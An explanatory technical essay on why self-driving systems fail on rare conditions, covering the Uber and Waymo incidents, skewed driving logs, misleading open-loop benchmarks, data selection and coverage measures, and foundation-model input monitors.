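Crash investigators can sometimes obtain a record of the software's internal decisions, which a track test lacks. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

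The unstable classification was a perception fault that more training images of people pushing bicycles might have reduced. But two design choices, which better images would not have changed, made it much more harmful. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it did not predict that Herzberg would walk into the car's lane. When it finally identified an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before responding, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

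One of Waymo's robotaxi recalls is a clearer case of a fault outside perception. In 2024 the company recalled 672 cars after one hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo said that the software had assigned the pole a low damage score and that its map lacked the alley's hard edge. The score determines how much the car tries to avoid an object, so a car could detect a pole correctly and still drive into it.

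In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Federal regulators had opened an investigation that October after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Waymo said that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's position. If so, more training data would not have made them visible, although a more cautious planner could have waited. In other incidents the car might have failed to recognise the lights, or recognised them and set off too early. The planner may also have learned from biased recordings of driving. An observer who sees only the car pass the bus cannot tell which of these faults occurred.

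Manufacturers rarely disclose what data they used for pretraining, or even whether they used self-supervision. Track tests, recalls and crashes can therefore show that a car behaves dangerously under some condition, but not whether the pretraining data caused the behaviour.

These failures occur in systems that can reduce crashes overall. Kidd and Spivey cite a finding that emergency braking with pedestrian detection lowers the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%. The same research found no benefit on unlit roads at night, and nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark. Waymo's own researchers reported that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its robotaxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human crash rates would predict. Rare situations, such as encountering a stopped school bus, make up a tiny part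 of those miles, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how the robotaxis handle them.

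## Skewed driving logs in prediction and planning

A car can detect a stopped school bus and still drive past it if its planner learned from recordings with too few such buses. Prediction and planning networks learn mostly from driving logs, which store sensor data together with the car's own movements. These logs need few labels because the recording already contains what happened next. But they mainly show what drivers usually do, which is drive straight.

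### Two kinds of target in one recording

Suppose a ten-second recording shows a car braking for a cyclist. Software can hide everything after the third second and train a network to predict it. A world model uses the earlier frames, and often the car's movement, to predict the rest of the scene, as in the self-supervised video prediction described earlier. A planner can instead be trained to predict the path the driver took. Although nobody has to annotate that path, researchers usually call this imitation learning because the path records a person's choice.

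Skewed logs affect prediction and planning differently. If hard braking is rare in the data, a world model may predict its consequences badly, while a planner may not brake often enough. *FPD-Drive* (2026), which describes a planner from the carmaker NIO and two universities, points out that logs also show only one path per scene, although several may have been safe.

Developers also use world models as simulators. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes one that generates seven camera views in response to a driving system's actions. If such a model renders rain poorly, tests in it do not reliably show how the system will drive in real rain.

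### What the logs contain

The ZYT team trained its model on millions of eight-second clips from vehicles that carry its production driving system. Dry weather, daylight and steady cruising were dominant in the raw logs, so the team kept the rare conditions and discarded many common clips. The rebalanced data was still skewed:

- Dry weather made up 93.7% of it, and rain, fog and snow together about 6.3%.
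- There was about twice as much daytime as night-time driving.
- Speeds above 86 km/h contributed less than 1%.
- Nearly half the navigation actions were straight driving, and left turns were about twice as common as right turns.
- Pedestrians and tricycles remained rare.

A final filter removed about 2% of the clips because a dirty lens or heavy precipitation had badly degraded them. This improves image quality but may also remove footage of the worst weather the cars encountered. The team gives no results by weather or time of day, so these figures show that the dataset is skewed, but they don't show a fault in the model.

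Public logs have a similar skew. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, 73.9% of the data is straight driving, according to Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*

Logs are also repetitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Data Necessary?*, pruned a million samples from nuPlan, another driving dataset. They divided the area around the car into grid cells and counted the path points Nᵢ in each. With N points in total, the entropy

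H = −Σᵢ (Nᵢ/N) log(Nᵢ/N)

is highest when the paths are spread evenly over the cells. The software kept the samples that raised H the most. A planner trained on 60% of the data scored 84.5 in simulation, against 84.2 with all of it, but with 50% the score fell to 79.1. The team had shrunk the planner from 4.1 million parameters to 300,000, and a full-sized one might need more of the data.

This entropy depends only on where the car went. If a wheelchair user waits at the kerb while the car drives straight past, the clip looks like any other straight drive, and the software may discard it.

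### A planner without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng et al., 2023) showed how much this skew could distort a benchmark. It tested a small network that received the car's past path and current motion but no camera or LiDAR data. The error was the distance between the planned position and the recorded one at the same moment. On nuScenes, the network's average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used sensor data.

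Li and colleagues repeated the test without the past path, because a human driver had produced it. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's velocity, acceleration, heading and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners. The table gives averages over one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Distance error | Paths that hit a road user or object | Paths that hit the kerb |
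|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (motion only) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD (cameras and motion) | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD (cameras and motion) | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Same VAD, tested with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD trained without motion data | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

Ego-MLP had the smallest distance error, although it could not detect roads, cars or people. Blanking every camera image stopped VAD from detecting anything but raised its distance error by only 9 cm. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 m. Li and colleagues conclude that the car's own motion dominated the plan. Blanking the images also increased collisions by almost two thirds and kerb strikes by half, although they describe its effect as minor. The cameras therefore did contribute to safety, but the distance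 error barely reflected this.

The skewed data helps explain this shortcut. On a straight road, speed and heading already predict the path well, so better camera features can reduce the loss only slightly. When Li and colleagues gave their own camera planner the motion data, it trained much faster, but its features often responded to the area beside or behind the car instead of the road ahead. This resembles the feature suppression described earlier for SimCLR, where one easy cue reduces the loss so much that learning another helps little.

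UniAD and VAD learned perception from labels, and the shortcut came from the planning data and the motion input. The experiment therefore does not show that self-supervised pretraining caused the problem.

### What an average hides

Only 13% of the nuScenes evaluation scenes involve turns. Suppose one planner is off by 0.3 m on straight roads and 3 m in turns, while another is off by 0.7 m everywhere. The first ranks higher because its average error is 0.65 m, although its 3 m errors in turns could put the car in the wrong lane.

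Li and colleagues found a real case of this with BEV-Planner, a camera planner that they trained on recorded paths alone, without motion data. Its error three seconds ahead was 0.78 m on straight roads and 1.23 m in turns. They then built a version that also learned to recognise the road map. The table gives the share of planned paths that led to a collision.

| Version | All scenes | Straight | Turning |
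|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths only | 0.59% | 0.40% | 2.25% |
| With map recognition | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.78% |

Map recognition cut collisions in turns by about two thirds, but the overall rate rose because most scenes are straight. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the version that was safer in turns. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the version with map recognition also started from weights pretrained on maps. The plain planner had an overall collision rate of 0.42% when it started from those weights, but Li and colleagues give no separate figure for turns.

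### What closed-loop testing adds

All these results come from open-loop tests, in which the planner proposes a path from a recorded frame, and the next frame comes from the recording regardless of that path. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and generates the next frame from the result, so errors can accumulate.

Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm to the left every second. In a three-second open-loop test, its error never exceeds 30 cm. In a closed-loop test, a 1.9 m wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane crosses the line after eight seconds. Few recorded drivers were in that position, so the planner has few examples of how to recover.

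In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, the planner of Zhai and colleagues scored 18.05 out of 100 and completed no route successfully, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). The planner also did poorly in *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with a wider range of driving behaviour, where it had the highest open-loop error of five planners and a closed-loop success rate of 1%. Its good results on nuScenes therefore depended on that dataset's simple driving as well as on the open-loop method.

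Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven planners. The rank correlation between distance error and closed-loop score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with better driving. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the error is clearly not a dependable guide. NAVSIM's open-loop score did better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Its formula is

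PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12.

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. If either is zero, the whole score is zero. The other terms measure time to collision, progress and comfort.

Closed-loop benchmarks also have flaws. Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, with one hazard each, in towns also used to train the planners. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between the score and time spent stationary was 0.97, and it fell to 0.06 when they corrected the metric.

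### Errors on the hardest trajectories

Forecasting models predict where other road users will go. They usually output several possible paths, and researchers score the one closest to what happened. On the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases, the best of five forecasts from *SAIL* (2026) was off by 6.84 m on average over six seconds and by 17.21 m at the end. Because these cases are so rare, their average error adds only 0.07 m to the average over all cases.

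*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average error of 6.21 m on its own hardest 1% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because SAIL ranks cases by final error and the other model ranks them by average error. In both papers, the hardest cases are those on which the paper's own model did worst, so the two models may be tested on different cases, and the errors are high because of how the cases were selected.

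Trajectories that are hard to predict are not necessarily rare. *CDKFormer* (2025) notes that earlier work identified unusual trajectories by how badly a simple motion model or a trained network predicted them. This method may include common events that are hard to predict, such as a parked car pulling out, and miss rare ones that are easy to predict, such as a car reversing slowly along an empty street. *CDKFormer* adds a statistical model of where trajectories end and counts uncommon endpoints as rare. The split between turns and straight roads is better evidence for comparing rare with common driving, because it does not depend on a model's errors. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of self-supervised pretraining.

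### Generating more turns

A developer can rebalance a driving log by generating more of the scenes it has too few of. The original training set for the planner FPD-Drive had about 240,000 real and simulated scenes, of which 63.2% were straight, 25.4% were left turns and 11.5% were right turns. To enlarge it, the team generated 158,800 scenes, of which 96,400 were right turns, 60,600 were left turns and only 1,800 were straight drives. In the combined set, about 38% of scenes are straight, and left and right turns make up about 31% each.

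The planner's score rose from 94.9 to 95.5 on NAVSIM's standard test, and from 55.9 to 58.1 on a harder test that also checks traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8 on the standard test, which the planner had already matched, so its further gain there is little evidence of improved safety. In the second stage of the harder test, where traffic responds to the car, compliance with the drivable area fell from 93.5 to 92.8.

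The team did not report separate scores for turns. It also did not report a comparison with 158,800 extra scenes in the original proportions, so the gains may come partly from having more data. The planner's encoder is DINOv2, which the team adapted with LoRA, leaving its original weights frozen. Any benefit therefore came from changing the planning data, and the experiment does not test the effect of the data used to pretrain DINOv2.

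### Selecting clips near past failures

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, chose 1,400 real clips from a pool of 9,924 over four rounds. They first sorted the clips into 240 categories, defined by six kinds of acceleration or braking, five kinds of turning and eight combinations of nearby road users, and drew from the categories that their existing data covered thinly. After training a first model, they also looked for clips that resembled its failures.

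Such categories are coarse: two of the selected clips were both categorized as "accelerating" and "straight", but in one the car had waited at a signal while a stopped truck blocked its view, and in the other it had waited for pedestrians to cross. The team therefore used a vision-language model to describe each scene, and a driving network's features to find clips that were unlike the training data but close to failed cases. AXE reports no measured gain from this selection, so it does not show that the method works.

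The planner's output also limits how much extra clips can help. The planner selects from 8,192 paths that software grouped from recorded driving, each based on at least five recorded or mirrored examples. If the set contains no tight U-turn, the planner cannot produce one, however clearly the encoder represents the scene.

### When rare data does not help

Repeating rare cases in the training data can make a model worse. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that repeating hard examples led a forecasting model to overfit irrelevant details. Generating varied cases similar to those the model got wrong worked better.

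Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, make the objection more general: a rare or difficult clip may be redundant, or its recorded path may be a bad example. They propose to value each clip by its effect on the planner that will learn from it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the planner on real data and score it on separate real scenes. Let Aⱼ be positive if scene j scores above the average and negative if it scores below.
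2. Estimate gᵢⱼ, the amount by which giving clip i slightly more weight in training would reduce the planner's loss on scene j.
3. Calculate the clip's value, ψᵢ = Σⱼ Aⱼ gᵢⱼ.
4. Add the clips with the highest values to the real data and retrain.

They applied this to 208,413 simulated clips and a planner called DiffusionDrive. The scores are from NAVSIM's extended metric.

| Training data | Standard test | Hard test |
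|---|---|---|
| Real only | 84.8 | 27.9 |
| Real and all simulated clips | 85.5 | 31.3 |
| Real and a random quarter | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| Real and PAD's quarter | 88.3 | 32.9 |

PAD's selection raised the scores by 3.5 and 5.0 points over real data alone. The gains over a random selection of the same size, which is the fairer measure of the method, were 2.6 and 3.7 points. On the standard test, most of the improvement over real data was in progress along the route, which rose from 87.6 to 96.6, while the collision score hardly changed, from 98.2 to 98.3.

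In a separate test, Xu and colleagues divided the simulated clips into five groups by value and retrained the planner without each group in turn. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.70 and 1.41 points, so some of the data was harmful. Removing the highest-valued group lowered the score by 1.30 points.

The clips' values barely agreed between three planners, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. The best quarters for any two planners shared about 15% of their combined clips, compared with about 14% for two random quarters. Xu and colleagues conclude that a clip's usefulness depends on the planner. Noisy estimates could also produce such low agreement, although PAD's selections improved all three planners.

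The formula may lead PAD to reject clips that would help where the planner is weakest, which is a concern for rare hazards. Suppose a planner does well on dry roads (A = 1) and badly on wet roads at night (A = −1). A clip that reduces the loss by 2 on the dry roads alone has a value of 2, while one that reduces it by 2 on the wet roads alone has a value of −2. PAD still improved overall performance on the hard test, but Xu and colleagues do not break the scores down by weather or road user. The values also depend on which scenes the developer uses to score the planner. If none shows a wheelchair user, the method cannot measure how much a clip helps the planner to avoid one.

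### Models that label or select their own data

Fleets record far more data than people can annotate, so developers often let existing models label or select the next training set. An error can then pass from one model to the next. If a detector finds 80% of wheelchair users, its labels omit the other 20%. If a second model trained on those labels finds only 80% of the labelled users, it finds 64% of all wheelchair users, and a third model with the same loss rate finds 51%. Real losses may be smaller, because a network can learn from the correct labels to recognise people the earlier model missed.

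*ZYT-World* uses labels from the cars' own perception software, which the team acknowledges misses some objects and detects others that aren't there. These labels include boxes that mark where the model should draw road users. The boxes for moving road users have five classes (trucks, cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians), so wheelchair users have no class of their own. If the software misses wheelchair users, the world model gets less training in drawing them on request, and systems tested in its simulations may encounter fewer realistic ones.

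Automatic labels can also affect which clips stay in a dataset. Lim and colleagues generated road maps with software and then discarded clips in which the car left the area marked as drivable. Some of those maps were probably wrong, but in other clips the driver may have left the road to avoid an obstacle. The filter would remove those rare and useful examples too.

*FPD-Drive* provides the closest measured evidence. It trained a student network on paths proposed by a teacher network. Without the teacher, the student scored 94.1 on NAVSIM, or 94.2 with a separate correction to its safety scores. With a teacher that had no extra information, the student scored 94.1 when the teacher's own scoring network selected the paths and 94.3 when a rule-based evaluator selected them. When the teacher could also see the recorded future frames, these scores rose to 94.6 and 94.9. In this experiment, the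 model's own labels therefore added almost nothing, while information from outside the model helped. The experiment does not demonstrate a harmful loop, because it covered only one round of training and the student did not deteriorate.

A human driver's actions can provide such outside information. Liu and colleagues describe Tesla's "shadow mode", which marks a scene for storage when the driver's actions differ from the path the software had planned. This can reveal errors that the software would not detect by itself. But if the software misses a wheelchair user at the kerb and the driver also continues straight ahead, the two paths match and shadow mode does not mark the scene.

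To measure the loop directly, researchers would need to let a model label its own data for several rounds and check each round's labels against human labels for rare road users. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for driving.

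## Measuring dataset coverage before deployment

Before deployment, developers can look for gaps in their data by comparing it with the conditions in which the system will work. Shadow mode can reveal gaps only once cars are on the road. Developers can count how many of the conditions they have listed appear in the data, estimate statistically how much they have not yet seen, or measure how far new images lie from the training images in an encoder's feature space. These methods describe the data, so finding a gap doesn't show that pretraining caused any particular error.

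### Counting combinations of conditions

An operational design domain usually starts as a written description. Before software can count anything, someone has to turn it into attributes with fixed values, for example:

| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorway, rural road, city street, car park | 4 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
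| Car's speed | Four bands | 4 |
| Nearest road user | Adult on foot, child, wheelchair user, cyclist, scooter rider, vehicle | 6 |
| View of that road user | Clear, partly hidden, mostly hidden | 3 |

Multiplying the number of values for each of the six attributes gives 3,456 full combinations. Few datasets hold enough examples of each combination, so engineers often settle for covering every pair or triple of values. Light and weather form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and all 15 choices of two attributes give 237 pairs in total. The 20 choices of three attributes give 1,234 triples.

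Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of valid combinations of t values and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in D. If the data contains 201 of the 237 pairs, its two-way coverage is 84.8%.

Removing impossible combinations makes the coverage measure more useful, but engineers can easily mistake a rare combination for an impossible one. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg ran software that did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A team that assumes pedestrians cross only at crosswalks might delete combinations where they cross elsewhere, then report full coverage.

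A dataset that covers every pair can also lack larger combinations, such as a wheelchair user on a rainy night. Because each frame covers 15 pairs, a few dozen well-chosen frames could cover all 237, which is too few to expect a network to learn from.

The measure should therefore be reported with counts. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a tool for checking datasets, treats balance and coverage as separate properties. A set with equal numbers of day and night frames is balanced by light but may contain no fog. Counts also have no simple relationship to performance. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied how often combinations appeared in the training data of several classical learning algorithms. Skew sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove its effect.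 This pilot study used one public dataset and did not test the neural networks that perception systems use.

### Comparing one dataset with another

A list of every valid combination may include many that a car will never meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in a short paper from Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, proposed comparing two datasets directly. If S is the training data and T is data from the place of use, their set difference combinatorial coverage is

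SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|.

The numerator counts the combinations that appear in T but not in S, so a high value means a large gap. Suppose the training data (S) contains 180 pairs, recordings from a new city (T) contain 150, and 135 appear in both. The training data then lacks 15 of the city's 150 pairs, or 10%. In the other direction, the city recordings lack 45 of the 180 training pairs, or 25%, which does not matter if the car will only drive in that city.

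The team illustrated the measure with a network that detects aircraft in overhead images of California. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a presentation from a US systems engineering centre, gives the sizes of the two datasets as about 22,000 images from the south of the state and 10,000 from the north. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report the results in a talk:

| Trained on | Used on | Combinations in the new area that the training data covers | Gap (SDCC) | Accuracy |
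|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | North | 88% | 12% | Fell |
| North | South | 98% | 2% | Did not fall |

The southern set was more than twice as large but covered fewer conditions. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a page from the online security research community SoS-VO, makes the general point that coverage measures can show where even large datasets are inadequate.

Two transfers are weak evidence, since a random guess would predict the direction of the fall half the time. The southern and northern images may also have differed in ways that the attributes did not record. Two later findings, cited in the 2024 talk, make the measure more credible. Retraining on a few images from the new area helped more when the team chose them to fill gaps in coverage than when it chose the same number at random. Networks were also more accurate on test images whose combinations all appeared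 in the training data than on those with a combination missing from it.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the usefulness of coverage measures depends heavily on the dataset. None of these results concerns an encoder known to be self-supervised, so they are evidence about data gaps in general.

### Attributes missing from the list

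The six attributes above do not include clothing. A dataset could cover all 3,456 combinations without including anyone wearing the reflective strips that caused several cars to fail in the IIHS and ADAC tests. If the team adds clothing with five values, the list grows to 17,280 full combinations, 2,419 triples and 357 pairs. But the team would have to suspect that clothing matters before adding it.

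Experiments can at least show which known attributes are worth including. In the same talk, Lanus and colleagues describe tests on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They systematically left values of an attribute, such as a type of landscape, out of the training data and checked whether the network did worse on images with the missing value. The effect on recall, the share of aircraft the network found, was clear for landscape type (p = 0.0007) and hour of day (p = 0.0011). It was less clear for image resolution (p = 0.024) and season (p = 0.038), and not significant for the satellite's viewing angle (p = 0.24).

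The team ran 15 such tests, for five attributes and three performance measures, so a few low p-values could arise by chance. Landscape and hour remain significant on all three measures after a strict correction for multiple testing. The talk does not give effect sizes, which a developer would need to decide which gap to fill first.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes using combinatorial testing to find a model's operating envelope, the conditions in which its performance is known, and to recognise when the model is leaving that envelope. A monitor based on a list of attributes can only recognise departures that involve those attributes.

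Coverage is also hard to measure in unlabelled pretraining data because a classifier has to predict each frame's attributes. Suppose 1,000 of a million frames show fog, and the classifier finds 90% of them but also marks 1% of the clear frames as foggy. It then marks 10,890 frames as foggy, of which only 900 (8%) show fog. A pair such as "fog and wheelchair user" may therefore appear covered even though every example is misclassified. Annotators can check the frames that supposedly fill the rarest combinations, which is much less work than checking the whole set.

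### Estimating what the data has not yet shown

Statistical estimates do not require a complete list of conditions. I. J. Good published one in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let N be the number of independent observations and N₁ the number of types that appear exactly once. The chance that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen is approximately

P(unseen) ≈ N₁ / N.

This is because, when one scene is removed from a dataset, its type is missing from the remaining scenes only if that type appeared once. If 120 scene types appear once in 100,000 scenes, then 120 of the 100,000 possible removals take out a scene whose type appears nowhere else. The estimated chance that the next scene is of a new type is therefore 0.12%, or about one in 830.

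The team cannot tell from this estimate what the unseen scenes contain or how dangerous they are. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides scenes into types. If "pedestrian on a crossing" is a single type, the first wheelchair user on a crossing does not count as a new type. A coarse enough division reduces the estimate to zero.

The rule of three applies when a test has produced no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

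p ≈ 3 / n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. To lower that bound to one in a million, it would need about three million trials without a failure.

The bound applies to the whole mix of trials. If 40 of the 10,000 trials involved a wheelchair user, the test shows only that the failure rate for wheelchair users is below about 7%.

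The rule also limits what a spot check of pretraining data can establish. If annotators look at 10,000 random images and find no wheelchair user, up to 0.03% of the full dataset may still show one. In a dataset the size of DINOv3's, with 1,689 million images, that is about 500,000 images. Finding none in the sample would show that wheelchair users are rare in the data, but the encoder may still have had examples to learn from.

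### Correlated frames and new places

Both calculations assume independent observations, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Suppose the 10,000 trials are frames from 100 drives, with 100 frames each. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of frames per drive and r is the correlation between results within a drive. With r = 0.5, the 10,000 frames are worth about 198 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. If all the frames in a drive give the same result, only 100 trials remain and the bound is 3%.

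Repeated frames can reduce the Good–Turing estimate of unseen scenes to zero even when some scene types are missing from the dataset. A camera that records ten frames a second captures a three-second encounter 30 times. If the 120 rarest scene types each appear in one such encounter, none of them appears in exactly one frame, so N₁ is zero and so is the estimate. Counting encounters or drives instead of frames avoids this.

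The frame count can be a poor guide to coverage, as real driving datasets show. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators look for 90 rare classes, from wheelchairs to harvesters, in 11 public datasets. The table shows how many they found in the training and validation parts of four of these datasets.

| Dataset | Frames | Rare classes present, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| WildDash2 | 5,068 | 80 |
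| KITTI | 14,999 | 47 |
| nuScenes | 80,314 | 56 |
| Mapillary Sign | 105,830 | 90 |

WildDash2 is one-sixteenth the size of the nuScenes selection but contains 24 more of the classes. The nuScenes frames come from short drives in two cities, which probably explains much of the difference.

Moving to a new operating area causes a worse problem, because both estimates apply only to the places where the data was collected. Suppose a company records its 100,000 scenes in a city without snow, then sends its cars to a city where 20% of driving is on snow. At least 20% of the new scenes are of a kind absent from the original data, rather than 0.12%. If the system fails in 1% of snowy scenes and never elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, nearly seven times the bound from the earlier test.

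If only the mix of conditions changes, the team can bound the failure rate in each condition separately and weight the bounds by the new proportions. For a condition with no trials, though, the only valid upper bound is 100%.

### Distance and density in feature space

Engineers can use an encoder to look for gaps without relying on a list someone has drawn up. They convert the training images and images from the intended place of use into features. If an image from the place of use has features far from those of its nearest training images, it may show something the training set lacks. BRIDGE's score for isolated images, described earlier, uses the same principle within a single dataset.

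A team can measure coverage by choosing a distance within which 95% of held-out frames from the original cities have a training frame. If only 80% of frames from a new city have a training frame within that distance, then 20% lie outside the covered region, compared with an expected 5%. Annotators can then look at the frames outside it and name what they have in common.

A density model estimates how common each part of the feature space is. The choice of model matters. As a simplified example with one feature, suppose day frames have values around 0 and night frames around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. 90% of the training frames are from the day and the rest are from the night. None are foggy, but fog would have a value of 5. The average of the training data is 1, so fog is 4 away from it and night is 9 away. A check based on distance from the average would therefore flag night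 before fog, even though the training data includes night frames and no foggy ones.

A Gaussian mixture model avoids this mistake by fitting several bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ).

Here f is an image's features, and πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the weight, centre and spread of cluster k. With one cluster for day and one for night, the density at a typical night frame is about 27,000 times the density at a foggy one. A normalising flow can fit more complicated shapes. It is a network that learns to transform the features reversibly into a standard bell curve, which lets software calculate the density of any image.

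### How four foundation models responded to driving shifts

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and Grounding DINO in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. Grounding DINO is a text-guided object detector, not a version of Meta's self-supervised DINO. The team, led by researchers at the car supplier Continental, used Cityscapes street images as the reference for most tests and did not retrain the encoders.

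They set each threshold so that it accepted 95% of new images from the familiar conditions. They then measured the share of shifted images that it also accepted, known as FPR95. A perfect monitor would score 0%, and one that could not tell shifted images from familiar ones at all would score 95%. The table gives results for one large version of each model, with the Gaussian mixture before the slash and the normalising flow after it.

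| Shift | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | CLIP (RN50x64) | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter synthetic fog | 72% / 52% | 89% / 83% | 76% / 67% | 79% / 36% |
| Denser synthetic fog | 35% / 9% | 73% / 54% | 26% / 21% | 17% / 0% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 51% / 33% | 88% / 80% | 62% / 47% | 26% / 5% |
| Synthetic rain | 10% / 0% | 61% / 35% | 1% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| Real rain | 52% / 58% | 71% / 58% | 26% / 22% | 60% / 35% |
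| Real snow | 38% / 34% | 49% / 28% | 5% / 3% | 24% / 4% |
| Real objects lying on the road | 45% / 59% | 39% / 46% | 23% / 37% | 32% / 16% |
| Indian roads | 12% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |

The DINO and DINOv2 monitors differ widely in performance, and neither is better in every test. In denser synthetic fog with a normalising flow, the DINO monitor missed 9% of the foggy images and the DINOv2 monitor missed 54%. On Indian roads with a Gaussian mixture, the DINO monitor missed 12% and the DINOv2 monitor missed none. In real rain, the two performed equally with a flow, but DINO did better with a mixture.

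Changing the density model can matter as much as changing the encoder. When Keser and colleagues added synthetic objects to street scenes, the Grounding DINO monitor missed 58% of the altered images with a mixture model and 2% with a normalizing flow. More elaborate density models are not always better. For real objects on the road, the lowest DINOv2 miss rate in the study, 30%, came from simply averaging an image's similarity to all the training images.

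The fog results are the easiest to interpret, because software added fog to ordinary Cityscapes scenes and changed nothing else. Indian street images differ from German ones in many ways, possibly including the camera, so a score of 0% does not show that the encoder detected unfamiliar vehicles or road users. The main tables also include only the two best versions of each model, so the results look somewhat better than they would if every version were included.

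Broader pretraining did not always improve detection. When tested on synthetic objects with a normalising flow, the monitor missed 53% of images using a Swin-B encoder pretrained on ImageNet labels and 2% using Grounding DINO's encoder. But in denser fog, the monitor missed 25% using an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 53% using CLIP's ResNet-50. These encoders differ in their data, labels and training tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

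Unusual images tended to cause more errors. The team trained a network on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene, then tested it on Indian images ranked by how closely they resembled the training data. The network's score for the overlap between predicted and true areas was 43.6 out of 100 on all the images, 46.9 on the most familiar half, and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. The ranking is therefore informative, but the 5.8-point gain required setting aside three-quarters of the images, which a car on the road cannot do.

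### When the encoder has the same gap

Feature-space checks are partly circular because they depend on which differences the encoder captures. If an encoder gives foggy and clear frames almost the same features, a dataset with no fog will appear to cover fog. For lighter fog, the DINOv2 monitor with a Gaussian mixture accepted 89% of foggy frames, close to the 95% of normal frames it accepts by design, so it would barely reveal the gap.

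An encoder that is insensitive to fog is not necessarily defective. Developers often train encoders to ignore changes in colour and sharpness so that they recognise the same object in different conditions. If the features still contain all the information about a pedestrian, the detector may work well in fog, and the missing fog frames may do little harm. If fog has removed that information, the detector will fail without warning from the monitor. Only a labelled test in fog can distinguish the two cases.

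The problem is harder to notice with rare objects. If an encoder represents wheelchair users much like people on foot, they will seem well covered even when the dataset contains few of them. This could happen with DINOv3's clusters and BRIDGE's scores. The shortage of examples may itself have caused the encoder to represent the two groups so similarly. A rare object may also be too small to affect the features of the whole frame.

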